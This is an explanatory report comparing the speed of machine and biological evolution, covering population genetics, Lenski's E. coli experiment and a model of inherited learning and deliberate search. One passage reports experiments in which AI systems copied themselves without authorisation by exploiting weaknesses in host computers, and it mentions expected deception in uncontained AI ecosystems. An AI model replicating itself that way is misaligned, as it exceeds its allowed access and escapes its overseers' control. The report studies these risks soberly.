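# How much faster machines could evolve than living things, and what communication adds

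## What does it mean to say that machines evolve?

Machine evolution is the idea that machines and computer programs change from version to version in a way that resembles biological evolution. New designs are based on old ones but differ a little, and some have more successors than others. Writers have made this comparison since the 1860s, and from the start they have remarked that machines change faster than organisms.

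In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an accompanying statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons why such systems could evolve faster than organisms. They could pass on acquired traits, and they could improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for a useful mutation. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

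This report examines the claim that machines may adapt so much faster than organisms that people cannot keep up. The second part of the claim is that communication between machines may widen the gap, because many systems can receive an improvement that one system finds, instead of each having to find it again. Both parts depend on what "evolve" means, and people use the word for several quite different processes.

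### The conditions for evolution

Suppose a flask of bacteria contains a weak dose of antibiotic. The cells differ from one another, which is variation. A few carry a version of a gene that helps them survive the drug, and when they divide, their daughter cells carry it too, which is heredity. Those cells leave more descendants than the rest, which is selection. A generation is one round of copying, from a cell to its daughters, and a lineage is a line of descent from one cell through its daughters and their daughters.

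A variant's fitness is roughly the average number of descendants it leaves in a given environment. Counting offspring is only a proxy, as *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* points out, since a thing can also persist by surviving. Small differences in fitness compound. Suppose the resistant variant begins as one cell in a million and leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the others. Its numbers relative to the rest grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it makes up half the population after about 145 generations. That could take days or millennia, depending on how long a generation lasts.

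None of this requires living things. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, describes simulations in which digital creatures try to move quickly across a terrain. Such a program might start with a hundred creatures, each with its own list of instructions for moving its limbs. In each generation, the program runs them all, keeps the ten that travel farthest, and copies their lists with a few random changes to make the next generation. The differences between lists are the variation, the copying is the heredity, and keeping the top ten is the selection.

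### What an AI system passes on

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which perform a very long sequence of simple arithmetic. The program represents the input, such as the words of a question, as numbers. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers until it produces an answer. A large model has many billions of weights, set by training rather than by hand. The training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates the direction of change for each weight that would reduce the error (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly that way. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It has a neural network at its core, along with written instructions (called prompts), stored notes and ordinary program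 code.

In an organism, nearly all the inherited material is DNA. In AI there are several candidates.

| Inherited material | What copies it | Where differences come from | What selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Ordinary file copying | Further training | Developers' tests; people's choice of which model to build on |
| Program code | Programmers, and increasingly AI agents | Edits, deliberate or mistaken | Tests; adoption by other projects |
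| Prompts and stored notes | Users and agents reusing text | Rewriting | Whether the agent completes its task |
| Training data | Developers reusing collections | Additions, filtering, text that models write | Performance of the models that learn from it |
| Chip designs | Factories working from design files | Engineers and design software | Cost, speed and buyers |

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, observes that an AI device reproduces simply when its algorithms are transferred to another device. The sources of variation are also multiplying. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* lists prompts, tool use, memory, training data, weights and source code among what AI systems now alter in themselves.

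This spread of inherited material makes it hard to say how long a generation is. A bacterium copies its whole genome when it divides, but an AI system has no single moment when everything is copied. An agent can rewrite a prompt in seconds, while a new chip takes years to reach the market. A figure for "the speed of AI evolution" therefore means little unless we know which material it refers to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess not only a model but also the agent system around it for the capacity to evolve. That seems right, since a model with frozen weights may be part of a system whose prompts, notes and code keep changing.

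### Three processes under one name

Training a single neural network is more like an animal learning during its life than like evolution. People sometimes call it evolution because the network improves through many small steps, but there is only one set of weights, adjusted in a calculated direction, with no population and no reproduction. Some methods are closer to evolution. In population-based training, several networks train side by side and the weaker ones copy the weights of the stronger. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, count this method as a relative of their own model. Ordinary training becomes part of an evolutionary process only when somebody copies the trained network and builds on it.

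*The succession of commercial models.* A company releases a series of models, each better than the last. This looks more like evolution, with lineages, extinctions and rivals, and most rates of AI progress are measured on it. But the heredity is loose, because a new model may start from fresh weights and still inherit its predecessor's code, data and methods, along with the habits of the engineers who made it. Cars descend from earlier cars in the same way, and Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, say that automobiles "evolve" as people manipulate their blueprints.

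*Self-copying software.* Computer viruses are the old example. Farmer and Belin recall one that crossed the ARPA network, a forerunner of the Internet, in the autumn of 1988 and brought computing to a standstill at many American universities and national laboratories. They noted that viruses met most of their criteria for life, but that random changes to a virus's code nearly always broke it and that new strains appeared because human programmers wrote them.

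AI agents may remove that obstacle, because they can write working code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. The three concede that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Copying supplies heredity, but evolution also requires the copies to differ in lasting ways that affect how many further copies each one leaves.

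Keeping these processes apart matters for the argument about speed. The clearest evidence of rapid change comes from training and commercial releases, where people own the computers and decide what to keep. The fear of losing control is mostly about software that reproduces on its own, and we can infer little about how fast such software would adapt from an AI company's fast release schedule.

### How improvements travel, and who selects them

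In Darwinian evolution, adaptation comes from the unequal reproduction of inherited variants. What an animal learns is generally not inherited, so a pianist's children have to learn the piano from scratch. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on improvements acquired during their lifetimes, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Trained weights allow this Lamarckian inheritance, because a copy of a trained network starts with everything the original had learned.

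A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so whatever comes up in a conversation is lost unless a program saves it as a note or a developer adds it to later training.

In Farmer and Belin's version of the giraffe story, the giraffe "realizes that it would be nice if its offspring could have longer necks" and does the genetic engineering. This involves design as well as inheritance. A system could pass on what it learned without ever choosing what to try next, so Lo and Zhao treat the two separately. In their scheme, a Lamarckian lineage learns and passes on what it learned. Under what they call agent-directed evolution, the system also generates variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best and decides how much searching to do.

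The improvements described so far pass from parent to offspring, which biologists call vertical transfer. Horizontal transfer is the passing of heritable material between lineages. Bacteria do it when one cell passes another a small ring of DNA that carries drug resistance. It happens constantly in software, where one team's code can turn up inside thousands of unrelated programs. In a summary of their paper on the news site Stuff, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could go further by predicting what function it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that provides it. Communication matters to the speed claim because a lineage with access to a network can take over discoveries that others have made, while one limited to vertical transfer has to make every discovery itself.

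Scenarios of machine evolution also differ in who does the selecting. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as they do with dogs and wheat. The biologist Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs" are a small example. They are branching line drawings grown from a few simple "genes". A person picks the drawings they like, the program breeds them with random mutations, and within a few rounds some of the drawings resemble real organisms. Modern systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI proposes changes to programs or agents and builds on those that score well, also fit the breeder scenario, because people choose the task and run the computers.

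In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce without human control and the open environment selects among them. A contained version existed by 1989. In VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues that Farmer and Belin describe, mutating programs competed for space in a computer's memory, and each memory location received a small, steady supply of the "resources" that programs needed to run. Where resources were plentiful, primitive self-copying programs arose spontaneously from random but structured starting conditions. They stayed inside the simulation and never became very complex. Müller and colleagues expect deception and parasitism in an uncontained ecosystem, while the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and elsewhere, disputes how close we are to one.

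### From Butler's letter to the third replicator

The novelist Samuel Butler read *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand, where he obtained a copy shortly after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and marvelled at the "gigantic strides" of machinery against the slow progress of animals and plants. He saw that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays in nature, which makes his picture a breeder scenario. He thought machines depended entirely on people to reproduce, though people had every interest in changing that. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and it is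 uncertain how far he was joking. Butler did not estimate how fast machines evolve or discuss machines communicating with one another.

Farmer and Belin developed the remark about speed into an argument from human culture. Their essay, published in 1991, predicts that within fifty to a hundred years artificial organisms will evolve extremely rapidly. Culture is already Lamarckian, since people pass on what they learn, and in perhaps fifty thousand years it has taken humans to the moon while their bodies changed little. Change is more efficient, they wrote, when acquired characteristics can be passed on directly and when innovation comes from conscious design "rather than random guessing". They gave communication much of the credit, because language made people better able to pass on what they knew. But human brains can absorb only so much knowledge. Artificial organisms that could rewrite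 their own "genomes" would extend the same process to the organism itself. The argument is an analogy and isn't based on measurements of machines. Farmer and Belin expected software to delay progress longer than hardware, which they thought would match the brain's raw computing power by about 2025.

George Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, emphasized exchange. Dyson, a historian of technology, revived the work of Nils Barricelli, a mathematician who in 1953 filled part of an early computer's memory with numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards and gave them rules for reproducing in a universe of 512 cells. Over thousands of generations, stable coalitions of numbers formed. Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing between coalitions, even though mutations were far more frequent. Dyson concluded that many lineages searching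 in parallel and trading their results find useful combinations sooner. The experiment is early but weak evidence that exchange speeds up adaptation, because Barricelli's rules let a number reproduce only in the presence of different numbers, which favored combination from the start. Dyson's larger view, according to his editor John Brockman, was that the World Wide Web is a networked, sentient being, but Barricelli's experiment does not support this.

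The psychologist Susan Blackmore bases her account on copying. A replicator is information that gets copied with variation and selection. In *Evolution's Third Replicator*, Blackmore (2009) counts genes as the first replicator, memes (ideas and habits that people copy from each other) as the second, and information that technology copies, which she called "temes" and later "tremes", as the third. In *Temes* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she noted that information seems to multiply at an ever increasing pace and said copying was the cause. Her critics thought she had attributed a will to mere patterns. Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) objected to her remark in a talk that temes "use us" to produce more computers, and Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009) found more handwaving than theory. Growth in the number of copies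 also doesn't show how fast machines adapt, since people can forward a photograph a million times without improving it.

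## How fast does biological evolution go, and what limits it?

Long generations slow adaptation. A human generation lasts about twenty-five years, while a bacterial generation can last only twenty minutes. Several other factors also limit adaptation, and how much each matters depends on the population's size and whether it reproduces sexually.

### Generation length

The longest-running evolution experiment began on 24 February 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski set up twelve nearly identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each lives in its own flask, in a liquid containing a little glucose. Every day, someone moves 1% of each culture into a fresh flask (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 75 days the laboratory freezes a sample of each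 population, so researchers can later revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

At this pace, the bacteria go through about 2,400 generations a year, which would take humans about 60,000 years. The Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* likens the experiment's first 75,000 generations to 1.5 million years of human evolution. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by September 2025 (Michigan State University, 2025). This pace is not especially fast for microbes, because the bacteria spend part of each day without food. Microbes can go through tens of generations a day, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*.

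*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that after 50,000 generations, a typical population grew about 70% faster than its ancestor when the two competed. The population improved in large steps over the first 2,000 generations and then more slowly, but a curve with no upper limit fits the data better than one that levels off.

### The supply of useful mutations

Selection can only act on variants that exist. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* gives the rate at which new variants take over a population as the number of new mutations per generation multiplied by the chance that each one eventually spreads to everyone. That chance is small even for a beneficial mutation, because it starts in a single individual and, as *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains, luck can easily eliminate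 it while it is rare. By a standard approximation, a mutation that gives a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading to everyone, so on average it has to arise about fifty times before it does.

If one birth in a hundred million produces a mutation with a 1% advantage, a population of a million would get one such mutation every hundred generations. But it would wait about 5,000 generations for one that lasts. A population of a billion would wait about five generations.

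A higher mutation rate helps in the same way, but less than one might expect. The bacteria in half of Lenski's populations evolved a much higher mutation rate, yet they improved only slightly faster than the others. Several of these populations later evolved a lower rate again, because most of the extra mutations were useless or harmful.

### How long a useful variant takes to spread

The resistant cell with a 10% advantage, one in a million at the start, needed about 145 generations to make up half its population. In general, a variant with advantage *s* (0.1 for that cell) that starts as one individual among *N* gets that far in roughly (1/*s*) ln *N* generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing the other half takes about as long again, because the old type dwindles at the same rate at which the new one multiplied. The total is

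*t* ≈ (2/*s*) ln *N* generations.

For an advantage of 1% (*s* = 0.01) in a population of one million, ln *N* is 13.8 and the variant needs about 2,760 generations. The table shows this in calendar time, with weaker and stronger advantages at the same population size for comparison.

| Advantage | Generations | *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks | Humans, at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27,600 | 11 years | 690,000 years |
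| 1% | 2,760 | 14 months | 69,000 years |
| 10% | 276 | 6 weeks | 6,900 years |

The time a beneficial mutation takes to spread depends far more on the size of its advantage than on the size of the population. A tenfold larger advantage cuts the time to a tenth, while a hundredfold larger population lengthens it by only a third.

The formula slightly overestimates the time. A more exact expression in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives about 2,100 generations for the 1% case. The time is shorter because the mutants that survive the early, risky stage are mostly those that happened to multiply faster than their advantage alone would predict. For humans the figures are rougher still, because each person carries two copies of most genes and the result depends on how the copies interact.

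### Interference between variants

A useful mutation can take thousands of generations to spread, and this slows evolution more in a population that reproduces without sex, because several such mutations often can't spread at once. If two useful mutations arise in different cells, the descendants of those cells compete, and the winners drive out the losers along with the losers' mutation. That mutation then has to arise again among the winners. Biologists call this clonal interference.

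Competition between useful mutations is mainly a problem in large populations. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* shows that a variant can spread without competition if the population is unlikely to produce another useful mutation in the meantime. In the imaginary population of a billion, more than 800 mutations good and lucky enough to succeed on their own would appear while one of them was spreading. So a larger population has no shortage of useful mutations, but most of the extra ones are lost.

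Sexual reproduction reduces the waste, because recombination (the shuffling of both parents' DNA) can bring two mutations together in one descendant. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* models this process in a population where no individual has both mutations at first. Some interference remains, and according to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, it becomes important when a new variant takes over about every two generations within one morgan, a length of chromosome that recombination cuts once per generation on average. Many bacteria can also pass genes to one another, but those in Lenski's flasks cannot.

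Interference helps to explain the best-known event in Lenski's experiment, the evolution of *E. coli* that could feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The liquid contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on it after some 31,000 generations, or about fifteen years. By 33,000 generations the citrate users dominated their flask, and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by 66,000 generations.

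Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from frozen samples to test whether any of the populations could have evolved to use citrate at any time, given luck, or whether earlier mutations had to make it possible. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, while bacteria from later samples produced some. This suggested that earlier mutations were needed, but not which ones.

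In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted an equivalent of the decisive mutation, which switches on a gene for importing citrate, into bacteria from many stages of the experiment. It gave the original strain an advantage of about 1%, compared with about 2% when it finally succeeded. But in the early years the bacteria were still picking up mutations that improved their growth on glucose by more, and any early citrate user would have lost to them. Some of those glucose mutations also made the citrate mutation harmful. It reduced fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, and by more than 20% in five of them. Citrate use spread only after further mutations had undone this harm and the general pace of improvement had slowed.

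The fifteen-year delay may reflect the strain of *E. coli* as much as the pace of evolution. Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that with a different strain, citrate use would probably have appeared quickly in every flask.

### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a limit on how often new gene variants can replace old ones, however many are spreading at once. For a new variant to take over, individuals without it must die sooner or have fewer offspring than those with it. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reconstructs the argument, using the term "selective deaths" for the extra deaths, or missing births, that result from lacking the new variant. If a fraction *p* of a population of *N* individuals already has the variant, and lacking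 it reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, there are *s*(1 − *p*)*N* selective deaths in each generation.

The total number of deaths needed for a variant to take over barely depends on its advantage *s*, because strong selection kills many individuals for a short time and weak selection kills few for a long time. In the simplest case, the total is *N* times the natural logarithm of 1/*p*₀, where *N* is the population size and *p*₀ is the variant's starting frequency. A variant that starts at one in ten thousand requires deaths equal to 9.2 times the population size, or about 18.4 times in a typical case for a species with two copies of each gene. Haldane used 30 times to be cautious. He also assumed that selection could account for at most about 10% of deaths in each generation. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives one replacement every 300 generations, or every 7,500 years in humans.

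This seemed too slow to account for the number of differences that biologists later found between the proteins of related species. Motoo Kimura concluded that most of those differences were neutral, meaning that they had spread by chance and cost nothing in selective deaths. Others questioned the limit itself:

- Warren Ewens pointed out that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every improvement then spreading, and such an individual probably doesn't exist. Using the best individual likely to exist in a population of a million, Ewens got about 20 generations for variants with a 1% advantage.
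- John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count towards several replacements if the individual who dies lacks several improvements. His model assumed, however, that the survivors could always produce enough offspring to refill the population.
- Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each started from the number of spare offspring that a population produces, which avoids the ideal individual altogether. But they kept Haldane's 10% for illustration, and arrived at 97 generations.

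Haldane's 10% was a rough guess from little evidence. Matheson and colleagues tested it on survival data for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight different conditions. In all eight, selection accounted for far more than 10% of deaths. Haldane's assumption corresponds to 1.1 offspring per adult for selection to choose from. With two per adult, the formula that gave 97 generations would give about 13. The plants grew for a single season in artificial conditions, so the data don't supply a replacement for Haldane's figure. Matheson and colleagues doubt that any general figure exists, because the limit depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding has thinned the population. Selection does have a real cost, but 300 generations is not a dependable estimate of how much it limits the speed of evolution.

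### How many bits selection can add

Another approach treats evolution as the accumulation of information in the genome. DNA has four letters, so fixing the letter at one position takes two bits, or two yes-or-no choices. If only the fitter half of a population breeds, choosing that half supplies one bit. Early estimates by Kimura and later by Worden put the most that such selection could add to the genome at one bit per generation.

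Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a much looser limit. Selection influences the choice of every parent in the population, so the total information it adds can be far larger than the amount from a single choice. Their upper bound is *NC* bits per generation without sex and 2*NC* with it, since each offspring then has two selected parents. *N* is the population size, and *C* measures how unequal reproduction is, equalling one bit when only the fitter half breeds. A population can approach the bound only if selection acts weakly on each of many genes. If selection is so strong that one variant takes over in a single generation, the old limit applies.

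Hledík and colleagues give a human-like example, with an effective population of 10,000 and mild selection (*C* = 0.03). The bound is 600 bits per generation with sex and 300 without it. At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some was later reversed. The difference between the two bounds understates the value of recombination, because in their simulations, populations without it maintained less information for the same amount of selection, due to interference.

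If a generation lasts 25 years, roughly as in humans, even 600 bits per generation is only 24 bits a year, about as much as three typed characters.

### Ten days on an antibiotic plate

Adaptation can take days when generations are short, the population is huge and a mutation gives a large advantage. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) filled a 120 by 60 centimetre dish with jelly in which *E. coli* could swim. The outer bands contained no drug. The next band inwards contained three times the dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli*, and the dose rose tenfold with each further band, up to 3,000 times the stopping dose in the middle. The researchers put bacteria in the outer bands and photographed the dish at intervals.

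The bacteria spread until they reached a dose at which they could not grow. Then a resistant mutant appeared at the boundary, and its descendants spread into the next band, where they stopped until another mutation arose. They reached the middle and covered it in ten days, and bacteria sampled there could withstand 10,000 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, the process took twelve days and resistance rose 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a similar experiment with ampicillin, in which the bacteria reached the highest dose within nine days.

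The spreading-time formula hardly applies here, because a resistant mutant could grow in fresh territory where its neighbours couldn't, rather than having to outbreed them over hundreds of generations. Adaptation still had to happen in manageable steps. When Baym and colleagues placed the highest dose directly next to the drug-free band, no lineage got across, but some did when there was a moderate dose in between. Some lineages had lost the ability to correct copying errors in their DNA and collected mutations much faster, but they reached the highest resistance at about the same time as the rest.

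Some of the most resistant mutants never contributed to the advance because they arose behind the front, where their relatives had already used up the food and blocked their way forward. When the researchers moved some of these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew at doses that those at the front could not survive.

### Why measured rates depend on the interval

For slower changes, such as those in fossils, biologists often use the darwin, a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* gives the rate in darwins as the natural logarithm of the final measurement minus that of the initial one, divided by the time in millions of years. A tooth that lengthens from 10 to 11 millimetres in 100,000 years evolves at 0.95 darwins.

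The 503 biological rates in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* range from 0.003 to about 298,000 darwins, with a mean of 3,187. Much of this variation comes from differences in the length of time over which people measured. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compiled rates from many sources and found that they fall as the interval grows. *Fluctuating selection* reports that the rate is roughly proportional to one over the elapsed time for intervals of up to ten million generations, which means the total change is about the same over short and long intervals. A 10% increase in size is a rate of 953 darwins if it happens in a century, but less than 0.1 darwins if it is the net change over a million years.

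One reason is that evolution often reverses. A beak may lengthen in dry years and shorten in wet ones, so it changes quickly from year to year but hardly at all over a millennium. *Fluctuating selection* suggests that most traits stay close to an optimum that moves very slowly. Part of the pattern may also be an artefact, according to *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals*, because rates are calculated by dividing by elapsed time, so plotting rate against time tends to produce a downward slope. Some researchers prefer the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations per generation. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* calculates rates in haldanes between every pair of 233 fossil and modern skulls and uses the trend to estimate the rate over a single generation.

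Because measured rates of change tend to be higher over shorter intervals, AI progress over a few years would look vastly faster than fossil change over millions of years even if the underlying processes were equally quick. Biological rates can also be very high over short intervals. A 10,000-fold rise in drug resistance in ten days is more than 300 million darwins, although biologists normally apply the unit to bones and teeth rather than to doses of antibiotic.

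## Why do inherited learning and deliberate search speed up adaptation?

Adaptation by natural selection takes time because a useful mutation has to appear and its carriers then have to outbreed the rest of the population. A lineage that learns and passes on what it has learned can avoid both delays. Farmer and Belin made this argument in words, and Lo and Zhao turned it into a mathematical model. They compare natural selection alone with selection plus inherited learning, and then add deliberate search.

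### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao's model has two actions and two states of the environment, which can be illustrated by birds that nest either on a plateau or in a valley. In a wet year the valley floods and only the plateau nests survive. In a dry year the sun scorches the plateau and only the valley nests survive. Each successful bird has *m* offspring.

A bird inherits *f*, its probability of nesting on the plateau. The probability of a wet year is *p*. If every bird in a lineage chose the likelier option, the lineage would die out the first time the other kind of year came along, so it does better to spread its bets. A large lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a wet year and *m*(1 − *f*) in a dry one. The average logarithm of that factor is

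ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*),

which is largest when *f* equals *p*. Growth regret is the amount by which a lineage falls short of this maximum:

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Close to the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so halving the gap cuts regret to a quarter.

Suppose the climate changes and the probability of a wet year rises permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. A lineage that still nests on the plateau 40% of the time has a regret of 0.081, so it typically grows about 8% less per generation than one that nests there 60% of the time. Lo and Zhao write this growth disadvantage as Δ.

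### Three rates of adaptation

When the environment changes, a small share of the population, *q*₀, happens to already have the behaviour that is now best. Lo and Zhao call these individuals and their descendants the adapted lineage, and everyone else the maladapted lineage. The adaptation rate is how quickly the whole population's regret shrinks in the long run. A rate of 0.1 means that regret falls by about 10% per generation.

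| Mechanism | What can change | Long-run rate | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The shares of the two lineages | 2Δ | 0.162 |
| Lamarckian | Also the maladapted lineage's behaviour, through inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 |
| Agent-directed | Also the maladapted lineage's behaviour, through search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2*G*ₙ(ρ) | 0.824 |

In the Darwinian case, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The adapted lineage grows relative to the other at a rate of Δ per generation, so the gap between the population's average behaviour and the optimum eventually shrinks at that rate. Regret depends on the square of the gap, so it eventually shrinks at twice that rate, 2Δ.

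With Lamarckian inheritance, the maladapted lineage closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in every generation. This fraction depends on how much an individual can learn in its lifetime and how faithfully it passes on what it learned. In the example λ is 0.10, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18, then to 0.162. Selection still operates, but it weakens as the two lineages become alike, and in the long run learning alone sets the rate.

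In the agent-directed case, the system generates *n* variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, between 0 and ρ. A small ρ means a hard problem, where even a lucky attempt makes little progress. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and that variant then learns as before. *G*ₙ(ρ) measures what the search adds, and is the average of −ln(1 − ρ*U*), where *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. For one variant and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.307.

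Each additional variant helps, but less than the one before. *G*ₙ(ρ) stays below −ln(1 − ρ), or 0.693 in the example, however many variants the system tries. The benefit grows without limit only when ρ is 1, which means a single attempt can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and even then it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *n*.

### Why rarity delays only natural selection

Lo and Zhao simulated the example 200,000 times, starting with one adapted individual in 10,000. The table gives the average number of generations until regret falls to a given fraction of its initial value.

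| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The Lamarckian rate is only 30% higher than the Darwinian one, yet the Lamarckian population reaches the 1% mark more than six times sooner, mostly because the adapted lineage in the Darwinian case starts out rare. Its size relative to the rest of the population grows by about 8% per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. For most of that time, the whole population behaves almost as it did before the change. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. A rare beneficial mutation is delayed in the same way, and the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/*q*₀. If half the population had been adapted from the start, the Darwinian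 case would have taken only about 40 generations.

A population that learns does not have this delay, because the maladapted majority can improve without being replaced by a minority. If nobody had the right behaviour to begin with, the learning population would still adapt, but the Darwinian population never would.

### What the ranking depends on

Inherited learning beats natural selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − *e*^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in the example, not far below the chosen value of 0.10. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to cut regret to 1%, longer than the Darwinian population takes, because slow learning improves the majority only slightly while weakening the selection that would otherwise have replaced it.

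Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, so their Darwinian population can never adapt if it starts without any adapted individuals. In a real population, a mutation could eventually supply the missing behaviour. On the other hand, starting with one individual in 10,000 that has exactly the right behaviour is generous, since many useful mutations are far rarer than that when the environment changes.

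The model measures time in generations, so its ranking does not show which process is faster by the clock. For bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, 145 generations take two days. For an AI developer who needs a week to train and test each version, 22 generations take five months. Search can also lengthen a generation. Extra variants need not take extra time if a system can test them in parallel, as in OpenAI's run of about 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem. If the system tests them one after another, each variant adds time, and there is a best number to try. When each variant adds 5% to the length of a generation and λ is 0.10, that number is nine for ρ = 1 and five for ρ = 0.5. It is zero for ρ = 0.005, because attempts on such a hard problem achieve too little to justify the extra time.

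The mathematics behind the three rates is sound and simple enough to check by hand (Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude supplied derivations of several results). But the model's most consequential assumption is that learning and search always go in the right direction, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem, finding that direction. Some of Lo and Zhao's variants make more progress than others, but none makes things worse. Most real mutations are useless or harmful, and so are many of the changes that a programmer or an AI agent tries.

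### Learning that offspring do not inherit

Learning can speed up evolution even when offspring inherit none of what their parents learned. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Giraffes that learn to stretch their necks well survive and leave more offspring, which gives later mutations for longer necks time to arise and spread through ordinary natural selection. Lamarckian inheritance, in which a giraffe passes on its stretched neck, could also lengthen necks over many generations, but it would require the body to translate a habit back into DNA. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains that this is biologically implausible.

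*How to Shift Bias* describes a 1987 simulation in which Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this. Each of 1,000 individuals had 20 genes, and each gene set a switch to 0, set it to 1, or left it open for the individual to learn. Only one combination of the 20 switch settings was useful. Without learning, an individual with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none, so selection had nothing to favour until an individual had all 20 correct, a combination that was one of about a million.

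Learners could make up to 1,000 random guesses at their open switches, and those that found the combination sooner had more offspring. An individual with ten correct genes and ten open ones had roughly a 60% chance of finding it. One with fifteen correct and five open would need about 32 guesses on average. With learning, each additional correct gene was an advantage, so selection could accumulate them one at a time. After 50 generations, average fitness was about 11.6 on a scale from 1 to 20, while without learning it would have stayed at about 1. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) ran the same simulation until the population became genetically uniform, and found that learning made the full combination a million times more likely to take over.

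Much of this effect comes from how easy the guesses were to make. A thousand individuals with a thousand guesses each can make a million attempts per generation, which is about the number of possible combinations. Without learning, the same population makes a thousand. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) goes further and calls the speed-up an illusion with computational origins.

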